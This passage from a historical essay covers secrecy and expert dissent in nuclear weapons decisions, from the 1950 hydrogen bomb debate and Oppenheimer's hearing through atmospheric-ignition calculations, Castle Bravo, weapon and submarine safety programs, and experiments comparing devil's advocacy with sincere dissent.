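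The commissioners also split. *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), a memorandum to Truman, records that AEC chairman David Lilienthal and two colleagues recommended against developing the weapon at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union through secret channels first, and to develop the weapon if that failed and the military agreed. All five told Truman that public discussion was inescapable, necessary and desirable.

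### A secret debate

Truman did not want a public discussion. A senator mentioned the Super on television on November 1, but no newspaper reported it until the Washington Post did on November 18. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), reports that Truman then summoned McMahon and the attorney general and told them to stop the leaks.

Secrecy also kept facts from people inside the government whose advice Truman needed. George Kennan, who directed policy planning at the State Department, was one of its main advisers on the Super. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Kennan never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had, how many it would soon have or how powerful they were. Kennan never asked for these figures, but without them he could not judge one of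 the advisers' main arguments, that the existing weapons were enough.

The AEC had the opposite problem, because its staff knew about the bombs but not about the military's plans for them. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the Defense Department had full access to the commission's technical information but gave the commission almost no military estimates in return, so commission staff tried to work out what military use a Super would have. The Pentagon may have had few estimates to share. The head of its liaison committee admitted that military analysts had not thought deeply about how to use the weapon, and General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told the advisers that its main value would be psychological.

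In January 1950 the Joint Chiefs persuaded Truman with a detailed written rebuttal of the scientists' arguments. Lilienthal asked permission to show it to Oppenheimer's committee but was told that Truman considered it confidential advice, so the committee never got to answer it.

The members had agreed to keep quiet about their recommendations, and mostly did. Fermi would not tell even Teller what the report contained. Rabi later regretted that the members had simply gone home, and accused the bomb's supporters of breaking the rules by lobbying. Galison and Bernstein suggest the supporters would have answered that Oppenheimer was lobbying too, that he had formal access to officials that they lacked, and that the supporters had broken no secrecy rules. McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word letter in favor of the bomb. No one lobbied for Fermi and Rabi's pledge, and there is no record that anyone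 asked them to explain it further.

### Seven minutes at the White House

In November Truman had asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson to advise him. Lilienthal and Johnson disagreed so sharply at the group's first meeting, on December 22, that Acheson didn't hold another until the last day and instead went back and forth between the two men.

Acheson had talked with Oppenheimer and Conant and could not see why American restraint would lead Stalin to hold back. Bundy thinks neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason for hoping it would. By January 19 Truman had read the Joint Chiefs' paper and said it "made good sense". By then reporters had learned of the dispute, and Truman wanted to decide before the public argument grew.

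On January 31 the three men agreed on a recommendation to go ahead and took it to the White House. When Lilienthal began to express his regrets, Truman cut him short. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and everyone nodded. "We have no choice," he said, according to an aide to Acheson. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman did not read the supporting analysis.

Truman announced that evening only that the AEC would continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. This was less than the crash program that all eight advisers had opposed and the Joint Chiefs had not requested. But in early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

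### The design that did not work

Nobody yet knew how to build the weapon Truman had announced. In the design Teller favored, an atomic bomb would heat one end of a body of liquid deuterium, and the fusion would then spread through the rest by itself. The fuel would lose heat very fast, mostly as radiation. Adding tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, would make the fuel easier to ignite.

Making tritium meant giving up many other weapons. A reactor uses one neutron to make an atom of either tritium or plutonium, but the plutonium atom weighs about 80 times as much. Each kilogram of tritium therefore took the place of about 80 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about a dozen bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

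In the first half of 1950 the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated by hand how the Super's fuel would ignite, and found that ignition would require several kilograms of tritium, far more than Teller had assumed. Ulam and Fermi then found that even if one end of the fuel ignited, the burning would probably die out before it spread. Computer calculations supervised by John von Neumann also suggested this. Hewlett and Duncan date the decline in the Super's prospects at Los Alamos to these months, just after the president had committed the country to it.

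The solution came in early 1951, when Ulam suggested using the energy of an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel before it burned, and Teller worked out that the bomb's radiation could do this. Nuclei collide more often in denser fuel, so the fuel can release energy faster than it loses it. The United States tested the idea in the Pacific on November 1, 1952, with an explosion about 700 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima.

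Oppenheimer then dropped his technical objections. He testified in 1954 that the 1949 program had been "a tortured thing", but that the 1951 design was so "technically sweet" that one could not argue against it. The moral case against the weapon had not changed, but he said in effect that that case would not have stopped people once they knew how to proceed.

The failure of the first design shows that the advisers had good technical reasons for caution, but it does not show that Truman overruled a correct forecast. The advisers had given the Super a better than even chance within five years, and the commissioners and Teller also put the chance of success at better than even. McMahon's committee seems to have come away from Teller's briefings with much less doubt, but the opposing scientists differed little on feasibility and disagreed mainly about whether anyone should build the weapon.

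### Was Truman wrong?

Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (Scientific American, 1975) that the advisers had been basically correct. He argued that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up in time, and he did not assume that Stalin would have held back.

The United States took 33 months to get from Truman's announcement to its first full test. If it had waited to begin until the Soviet Union tested a bomb partly powered by fusion, in August 1953, the same pace would have produced an American weapon in about May 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first two-stage bomb, a more powerful kind, in November 1955. By this rough estimate, the United States would have been about six months behind, but it would have had more than a thousand atomic bombs in the meantime. The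 estimate assumes that American scientists would have found the right design as quickly as they did in 1951, and that the Soviet program would have gone no faster. It also relies on Soviet test dates that nobody could have known in January 1950.

Defenders of Truman's decision point out that the Soviet Union had already set up a group to study the hydrogen bomb in 1948. Andrei Sakharov, who belonged to it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for either a trick or a sign of weakness. This is strong evidence against the majority of the advisers, who hoped to set an example. It weakens York's argument much less, because that argument does not depend on Soviet restraint.

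Bundy took a position between the two. He found York persuasive on the technical question but not on the political one, because no president could have survived a Soviet breakthrough after deciding alone to stay out of the race. He thought Truman made the right decision given the options presented to him, but criticized those options for leaving out a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Fermi and Rabi had suggested essentially this idea in their annex. Such a ban would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, since American aircraft had detected the first Soviet atomic test from its debris.

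The obvious weakness of such a ban was that the first proof of cheating would be a successful test. This matters less if York's timetable is right, because the United States could then have recovered from a breach. Stalin might well have refused the offer, as Bundy concedes, but the United States would have lost little by asking him, and theoretical work could have continued in the meantime.

### Secrecy or disagreement

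In 1945 secrecy and the chain of command certainly stopped the petition and kept Congress and the public from hearing of the question. It is much less clear that they determined whether the bomb was used. The Interim Committee did hear the idea of a demonstration, which four eminent physicists advised against, and Bard, a committee member, argued for a warning. Stimson already worried about a nuclear arms race and had raised it with Truman in April. Leaders who wanted to end the war, and had spent $2 billion on a weapon to do so, probably would have used it even if the petition had arrived on time.

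The case for disagreement is even stronger in 1950, because Truman had had the advisers' report, with both annexes, since November 9, 1949. Acheson listened to Oppenheimer and Conant at length. The two scientists lost because their argument from example was weak and Truman feared facing a Soviet hydrogen bomb without one of his own. A public debate might have pushed him the same way. McMahon, the bomb's most determined advocate in Congress, urged him to take the question to the people.

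But secrecy did affect which options reached Truman. It kept the advisers from answering the Joint Chiefs, left Kennan without basic figures and discouraged Fermi and Rabi from promoting the one proposal that might have appealed to both sides. It also set the deadline, because Truman hurried to decide before the newspapers caught up, which left no time for better staff work. Bundy thought fear of the Soviet Union mattered more than secrecy or bureaucratic habits, and this seems right. He also suspected that Oppenheimer's dislike of the bomb's promoters had pushed him toward flat opposition rather than compromise.

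The advisers made themselves easier to dismiss by combining technical advice with moral and political judgments. In 1945 the scientific panel, which included Oppenheimer and Fermi, had said that scientists had no special competence in politics. In 1949 both men condemned the hydrogen bomb largely on moral and political grounds, and McMahon told his committee that Oppenheimer and his associates had gone far beyond their competence. Hewlett and Duncan think the advisers lost the protection that technical advisers normally enjoy because they went beyond technical questions.

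### The Oppenheimer hearing

In November 1953 William Borden, who had helped McMahon write his long letter to Truman, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Strauss, by then chairman of the AEC, offered Oppenheimer the choice of resigning as a consultant or facing a hearing, and he chose the hearing.

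A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case over four weeks in April and May 1954. Most of the charges concerned his communist friends and relatives before and during the war, and a false story he had told security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. He admitted the lie, and these charges would have troubled many security boards of the time. But the AEC also charged that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision. His lawyers had no clearance, so they had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets, while the commission's lawyer could confront him with classified papers. The FBI had also been listening to his conversations with his lawyers.

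Teller testified that he would feel "more secure" if the country's vital interests were in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. Its chairman, Gordon Gray, said that Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb was not itself a reason to deny clearance, but he thought an adviser on such matters should be genuinely convinced that the country needed the "strongest possible offensive capabilities". Bundy noted that Eisenhower would have failed this test. On June 29 the AEC upheld the board's decision four to one, citing Oppenheimer's character and associations. Henry Smyth, who had opposed the Super with Lilienthal in 1949, cast the only vote for him. The clearance would have expired the next day anyway. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the AEC's decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

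Oppenheimer gave his advice in 1949 at the commission's request and in confidence. Confidentiality kept the advice from the public, but not from officials who might later use it against him. An adviser who watched this happen had good reason to see disagreement as riskier, even in a closed meeting and even if the government had never punished anyone for an opinion alone.

It is hard to know how much later advisers held back, because nobody records the advice that people decide not to give. Some of the most prominent critics kept their influence. Rabi and Hans Bethe, a physicist who had refused to join Teller's project in 1949, both advised Eisenhower in the later 1950s and helped move him toward a ban on nuclear tests. Unlike a young physicist at a weapons laboratory, they were famous, had university posts and did not need a security clearance to keep working.

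## Safety judgments inside nuclear weapons programs

The decision to build the hydrogen bomb was partly moral and political, and physicists had no special authority on that part. The weapons programs also faced technical questions that only people with clearances could answer, such as whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, how far fallout would travel, and whether a bomb could go off in a plane crash. The people who answered these questions seldom had outside reviewers, though they got some of the answers right.

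### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley to discuss bomb design, and Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for more nuclei to fuse, the reaction might spread around the world.

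Oppenheimer took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, at Compton's vacation home in Michigan. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded they needed further experiments to rule the danger out. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe had estimated how often nitrogen nuclei would get close enough to fuse, and found it "incredibly unlikely". In a 1991 interview that Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that this estimate quickly convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer too when he came back.

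Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Bethe had to rely on theory. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski. The best-known version of the argument is LA-602, a secret report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after Trinity, the first atomic test. It compares two rates. Fusion releases energy, per nitrogen nucleus, at the rate

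½ × *n* × ⟨*σv*⟩ × *Q*

where *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimeter of air, *σ* is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, *v* is their relative speed, and *Q* is the energy from one fusion. The brackets mean an average over all the speeds in the hot air, and the half avoids counting each collision twice. Against this gain stands a loss. The hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away as x-rays, and the surrounding air is too transparent to trap them. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Konopinski and his colleagues called the loss divided by the gain the safety factor.

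They deliberately overestimated the energy gain by assuming that practically every energetic collision led to fusion and that each fusion released 17.7 million electron volts, the most they thought realistic. Even then, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, as *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explains. It was that low only at temperatures of around 100 billion degrees, tens of thousands of times hotter than a bomb makes the air. At lower temperatures, the energy losses were thousands of times larger than the gains.

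To ignite the atmosphere, a bomb would also have to heat a large enough volume of air. The helium nuclei that fusion produces travel about 57 meters before they stop, so a much smaller hot region would lose most of its energy. By a rough calculation, heating a sphere of that radius to 100 billion degrees would take about 18,000 megatons, nearly a million times the energy of the Trinity explosion. LA-602 assumed that at most 1 percent of a bomb's energy would be available for this, so a bomb the size of Trinity would fall short by a factor of about a hundred million.

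Konopinski and his colleagues were inconsistent about how certain they were. They began their abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, by writing that no chain of reactions "is likely to be started". They ended it more firmly, writing that a further loss of energy from electrons to light would make a chain reaction in air impossible, even with far larger bombs. Yet they closed the report by asking for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Bethe likewise told a Senate committee after the war that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely", Time reported. By 1976 he was saying there had been no chance at all.

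He had better grounds by then. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge built an accelerator that could measure these reactions, and the measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who made them, said that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the data mattered. This probably did little harm, since they had a well-defined quantity to measure.

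### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton that made the episode famous. According to Nautilus's account of her article, Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the calculated chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. If Nautilus's version is right, people who cite three in a million as the physicists' estimate are confusing Compton's limit with the calculated risk, which Buck said was slightly lower.

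No known calculation produced such a figure. LA-602 gives a ratio between two rates of energy, which cannot be converted into a probability of disaster. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's much better ones. If so, Compton, the official whom Oppenheimer had alarmed, never learned exactly why the physicists had stopped worrying.

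A probability does make sense if it includes the chance that the argument is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about tiny risks in general in 2010. The risk is

P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

If the argument is sound, ignition is impossible and the first term is zero. If there was a one in 1,000 chance that the argument had a serious flaw, and a one in 300 chance of a real danger if it did, the risk was about three in a million. Nobody in 1945 could have estimated either number well. In 1942 the same physicists had wrongly believed that an atomic bomb would easily ignite liquid deuterium. But they had overestimated how easily fusion starts, so correcting the mistake made the atmosphere look safer.

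Everyone who checked the argument that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere before Trinity worked on the project. It helped that a senior physicist had raised the danger, that able colleagues took it up at once, and that in 1942 there was not yet a test to postpone. Daniel Ellsberg wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he had found no evidence that the physicists told civilian leaders about the danger. They therefore decided by themselves that the remaining doubt was acceptable.

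Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist outside the weapons program, objected in 1946 before an underwater test. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics but thought the case for running even a slight risk was very weak. His letter reached General Groves, with no clear effect. That March, Bethe explained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that most of a bomb's weight is inert material, so whatever surrounds the bomb gets far less hot than its core. His article let outsiders follow part of the reasoning, although LA-602 itself stayed secret until 1979.

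### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had expected 6 or 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The test, called Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons, still the most of any American explosion.

The usual explanation is that the designers misunderstood their fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives a version of it. About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers supposedly treated as inert. But a fast neutron can break lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, and both the tritium and the neutron promote fusion.

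Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. Both work at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb. They agree that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. A paper published on the day of the test put the likelihood of the reaction at about a seventh of the modern value, and by July Los Alamos had raised its estimate more than sixfold. But in modern simulations lithium-7 contributed little to Bravo's yield, and the Livermore laboratory got similar results with its own computer codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect errors elsewhere, perhaps in the understanding of how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the reason may never be fully known.

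The detailed calculation is in an internal laboratory report, so outsiders largely have to trust the two laboratories' account. Still, the laboratories have little reason to invent a correction that leaves the mistake unexplained. The old explanation had also appeared in Los Alamos documents, so the people best placed to learn from the error had misdiagnosed it for decades.

Bravo's high yield does not fully explain its fallout. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) traces the planners' misjudgment of the fallout to a theory about the mushroom cloud. After the 10.4-megaton Mike test in 1952, surveyors could account for only about 5 percent of the radioactive debris. The rest seemed to have stayed in the stratosphere, where it would lose most of its radioactivity before coming down. For Bravo, the planners therefore modeled the source of dangerous fallout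 as a 15-mile-wide column that stopped at the base of the stratosphere.

The planners also added margins of safety. They planned for 12 hours of fallout instead of six, counted smaller particles and widened the danger zone. They kept the rule that high winds must blow the cloud away from inhabited islands, even though their weather officer suggested relaxing it. But none of these precautions allowed for the theory itself being wrong. Harold Plank, who had directed the planes that sampled Mike's cloud, reported in July 1953 that debris might have fallen from the part of the cloud in the stratosphere. The planners reasoned that particles falling 5,000 feet an hour from 60,000 feet would take 12 hours to land, and by then would be too scattered and weak to matter.

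The top of Bravo's cloud spread to about 100 miles across, and coarse coral debris fell out of it fast. Fallout reached Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses. The task force evacuated 28 American servicemen from a weather station on Rongerik the next day, but did not remove the people of Rongelap until March 3. The 23 crewmen of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, also fell ill, and one died that September. The boat had been outside the danger area, but Lewis Strauss, the AEC chairman, told reporters that it must have been well inside.

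Nobody knows what the error in the yield forecast was, so nobody can say whether outside reviewers would have caught it. Bates and Chadwick say that by 1954 a physicist could have predicted the lithium-7 reaction from what was already known. Pointing this out would have been correct but would not have fixed the forecast. However, a separate team had once found a serious error in the American program. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how the Americans spent two years without considering a uranium bomb that used fast neutrons, the only kind that would work, until British scientists told them about it. The British had been working on their own bomb, so they had not started from the American assumptions.

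Reviewers would have had a better chance of foreseeing the fallout. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an account critical of the testing program, points out that earlier tests had already fogged photographic film and caused radioactive rain, though those traces did not prove that people 110 miles away were in danger. Lieutenant Colonel N. M. Lulejian, an Air Force fallout analyst, said afterward that scaling up the results of a small Nevada test would have revealed the danger. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that Navy scientists had done this months before, and that their estimate put the inhabited islands well clear of the fallout. Kunkle and Ristvet wrote for the agencies involved, but the map they reproduce supports them. Even without a better theory, it would have been enough for reviewers to ask what would happen if debris did fall from the stratosphere, and to have a few hundred people moved before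 the test.

### Bombs in crashes and fires

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of nearly 4 megatons each. One went through most of the steps toward detonation as it came down by parachute. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designs most of the nonnuclear parts of American weapons, reviewed the accident in a secret 1969 memo. He concluded that only one of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, a low-voltage switch, had prevented an explosion. A short circuit during the breakup could have defeated the switch too. The public first read the memo in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it.

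In 1968 the government set a standard for new weapons that a crash or fire should have no more than one chance in a million of causing a nuclear explosion. Sandia's engineers then studied what accidents do to electronics. Stan Spray showed that a charred circuit board can conduct electricity where an intact one would not, so current could bypass a safety switch. The engineers therefore sealed the firing circuits behind a barrier. A "strong link" lets power through only when it receives a pattern of signals that stray current is very unlikely to produce. A "weak link", a part the bomb needs to explode, is designed to fail in a fire before the strong link can.

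Adding these devices to old weapons was much harder than inventing them. Schlosser tells the story in *Command and Control* (2013), largely from the point of view of Robert Peurifoy, who led weapons development at Sandia from 1973. In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, warned the AEC in writing that some weapons carried by aircraft fell short of modern safety standards. Air Force and Pentagon officials mostly preferred to spend the money on new weapons. Some also feared that extra safety devices might stop a bomb from working in a war. Another argument was that no American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. Shuttle managers reasoned in much the same way from their safe flights.

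The accident record proved very little about the safety of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon has listed 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Even if each accident had carried a 9 percent risk of an explosion, there would have been about a 5 percent chance that none occurred. Some of the bombs also did not have their nuclear cores installed. Nobody could tell from this record whether the risk was one in a million or thousands of times greater.

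In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear missiles caught fire at a base in North Dakota, and a strong wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. Missiles of this type stayed on alert planes for almost ten more years. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney removed them in 1990, after the Washington Post reported on the safety problems. The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the whole stockpile. The Drell panel had full clearances, and Foster had once directed the Livermore laboratory, but the panel answered to Congress rather than to the officials who had resisted the changes.

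The panel's report that December supported Sandia's main concerns. Only a little more than half of American weapons had the modern electrical safety system, 13 years after it entered service. The panel also questioned the safety of the newest submarine missile, the Trident II, because its warheads sat around a rocket motor and used a conventional explosive that was easier to set off by accident than an available alternative. The government soon retired many of the older weapons, but the report was not the only reason, since the end of the Cold War made this far easier. Officials with the power to act on Sandia's warning had known about it for 16 years before the report and had not done so.

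### Secret reactors with a strong inspector

The US Navy has also kept its reactor designs secret, and says it has never had a reactor accident in more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation. Admiral Hyman Rickover built its reactor program, Naval Reactors, and ran it from 1949 to 1982. This one office controls reactor design, crew training and operating rules. Its director reports to both the Navy and the Energy Department and normally serves eight years, much longer than most officers stay in a post. The office keeps its own representatives at shipyards and laboratories, and commanding officers write to the director about problems.

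The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited Naval Reactors as a model for NASA. It praised the program's several routes for reporting problems and its insistence on hearing minority opinions, and noted that the program had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident. The program's secrecy also has limits, since the civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews new naval reactor designs but does not license them.

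The Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, began after the USS Thresher sank on a test dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in the sea. SUBSAFE covers the parts that keep water out and those that help a flooding submarine reach the surface. For each part, the builder has to produce evidence that others can check, such as a measurement or a test record, and the submarine cannot dive until it is certified. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule cannot waive a requirement, because a separate authority controls the technical standards. Safety auditors form a third group, separate from both.

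The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Better designs and materials explain part of this improvement, and many of the submarines lost earlier were small and primitive.

Both programs have had records falsified. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the USS Hampton had skipped checks of the reactor's cooling water and forged the records. In a worse case, the head of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls from 1985 to 2017. SUBSAFE's reviewers were independent, but the test results they were checking had been falsified for more than 30 years.

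### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who could check the judgment | What experience could teach | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | Senior physicists on the project | Little before Trinity, then laboratory measurements | Low in 1942, high by 1945 |
| Castle Bravo | Scientists working to a test schedule | Few large tests, and most of Mike's debris never found | A whole task force kept waiting |
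| Warhead safety | Sandia engineers with no power over deployed weapons | Accidents that happened not to cause an explosion | Money and, to some officers, readiness for war |
| Naval reactors | A central office with authority over design and operation | Daily running of many similar reactors | One ship out of service |
| SUBSAFE | Technical and safety staff outside the manager's control | Tests of individual parts, and regular dives | One submarine held in port |

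Sandia's engineers understood the danger as well as anyone, but their independence achieved little because they had no authority to ground a plane. SUBSAFE's staff can keep a submarine in port, and their job is easier in some ways. Inspectors can test a familiar part like a pipe joint before anyone's life depends on it, while Bravo's planners had only one previous explosion of comparable size to learn from. Holding back one submarine also hardly weakens the fleet, so its managers have less reason to fight the decision.

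These lessons are plausible, but five cases cannot establish them. Three features, each present or absent, can combine in eight ways, so some combinations have no case. Hindsight could also distort these judgments, as it could in the groupthink research. The submarine programs had other advantages, including generous budgets, Rickover's exceptional influence in Congress and crews whose lives depended on the work. All five programs were secret, so comparing them cannot show how much secrecy hurt or helped. The naval record shows only that a secret program can give safety staff the power to say no.

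## Experiments on assigned critics and real dissent

The Navy gave its submarine inspectors the power to stop work. A simpler remedy is to change how the deciding group argues, for example by telling one member to attack the plan. This requires no new office and can rely on people who already have clearances. Psychologists and management researchers have tested several such procedures, mostly on students.

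### Four ways to arrange a disagreement

Many experimenters use a form of devil's advocacy in which half the group writes down a recommendation and the facts and assumptions behind it. The other half criticizes all of this but doesn't have to propose an alternative. The first half then revises the plan, and they repeat the process until both halves accept it. In an ordinary committee, one person may play the critic.

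In dialectical inquiry, half the group reverses the main assumptions behind the first plan and builds a rival plan on the reversed ones. The two halves debate until they agree on which assumptions to keep, then write a recommendation based on those. At Chernobyl, for example, one team could have assumed that the emergency system would always reduce the reactor's power, and the other would have had to plan for a system that increased it. The management researcher Richard Cosier suggested that groups might get the same benefit from criticism alone, without a second plan.

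The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem for a group that has nearly made a decision but has not yet committed to it. Sookocheff's *The Premortem* describes how the leader asks everyone to imagine that a year has passed and the plan has ended in disaster. Each person then spends five to ten minutes writing a short history of what went wrong. Because the whole group has been asked to find faults, nobody looks disloyal for doing so.

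A group can also collect written judgments before anyone speaks. Each member writes down an estimate and the reasons for it, so that nobody can adjust to the leader's view. Suppose the members' errors all have the same typical size *s*, and any two members' errors have a correlation of *r*. The typical error of the average of *n* judgments is then

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Averaging five members' estimates reduces the error by 55 percent if their errors are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because everyone has just heard the director, the reduction is only 18 percent. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students answered factual questions several times. Seeing one another's estimates made their answers more alike without making the group more accurate.

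In the early 1950s, the RAND Corporation put a secret question to seven experts, who answered in writing and did not meet. It asked how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After several rounds of questionnaires and some adjustment by the researchers, the highest answer was only about twice the lowest, though that does not show that the final answers were right. Groups should probably exchange facts before votes, because Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who learned their colleagues' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts they then received.

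### Kennedy's advisers in October 1962

Janis made nine recommendations for preventing groupthink. He wanted leaders to hold back their own preferences at first and to ask every member to voice doubts. Separate groups should work on the same question, and the main group should sometimes split in two. Members should consult trusted colleagues in their own departments, and outside experts should attend some meetings. Someone should play devil's advocate at each meeting. The group should study its rivals' warning signals carefully and hold a "second chance" meeting to air remaining doubts before a final decision.

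Kennedy's advisers followed several of these practices during the Cuban missile crisis, ten years before Janis published the list. On October 16, 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. At the first meetings that day, he and most of his advisers expected to bomb the missiles. Over the next four days, Kennedy stayed away from some of the discussions. Dean Acheson, by then out of office, joined in, as did Llewellyn Thompson, a State Department adviser who had recently been ambassador in Moscow. By Janis's account, Robert Kennedy and the president's aide Theodore Sorensen had the job of challenging whatever the others said. The advisers also divided into groups that wrote papers for a blockade and for an air strike, then exchanged and criticized them before Kennedy chose the blockade. This was close to dialectical inquiry, except that the groups already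 disagreed.

Secrecy helped during the Cuban missile crisis. Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that if the crisis had become public and the president and his advisers had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen something much more dangerous. But his account of himself is flattering. The president secretly taped many of the meetings, and on the tapes Robert Kennedy often sounds more eager for military action than he does in the book.

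One success cannot show which practice helped, or whether any did. The president also kept some of the process closed. On October 27 he and a few advisers agreed to promise privately that American missiles would leave Turkey, without telling the rest of the group. The advisers also lacked facts that debate could not supply. They greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba and did not know that nuclear weapons for use against an invasion had already arrived.

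### Assigned critics against consensus

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had 120 business students work on a company case in groups. Some groups used devil's advocacy, some used dialectical inquiry, and the rest sought consensus through open discussion. Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of the first two kinds of group above those of the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy.

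In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) compared groups' recommendations with those their members had produced alone. Groups that used either conflict procedure did better than their average member, but consensus groups did not.

Charles Schwenk pooled the laboratory experiments in 1990. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. The comparison group usually received a single expert plan with no criticism, so it was easy to outperform.

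Researchers disagree on which procedure is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found that devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions in a study of 25 groups, the reverse of the 1986 result. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports that dialectical inquiry did best in a business simulation with students and experienced managers. There is fairly good evidence that some structured criticism is better than none, but it gives little reason to prefer one form over another.

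### When the critic does not mean it

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, objected that these experiments had compared assigned criticism with no criticism rather than with sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes how her team made that comparison. Each participant discussed a compensation case with other people whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of them favored low compensation, as the participant did. In some sessions another person argued for high compensation, using the same words whether sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

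Afterward the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an assigned critic mostly thought of more reasons for their original view, while those who had faced a sincere dissenter thought about both sides. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to believe the assigned position, one known to disbelieve it, and one whose real view was unknown. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, including the advocate known to believe the assigned position.

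Some of this discounting is reasonable. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a test is dangerous. An engineer would object 60 percent of the time if it were dangerous and 20 percent of the time if it were safe. A sincere objection should raise the manager's estimate to 43 percent before he hears any arguments. A devil's advocate objects either way, so that objection alone should not change the estimate. But a devil's advocate's arguments still deserve as much attention as a sincere objector's, and in Nemeth's experiments they received less.

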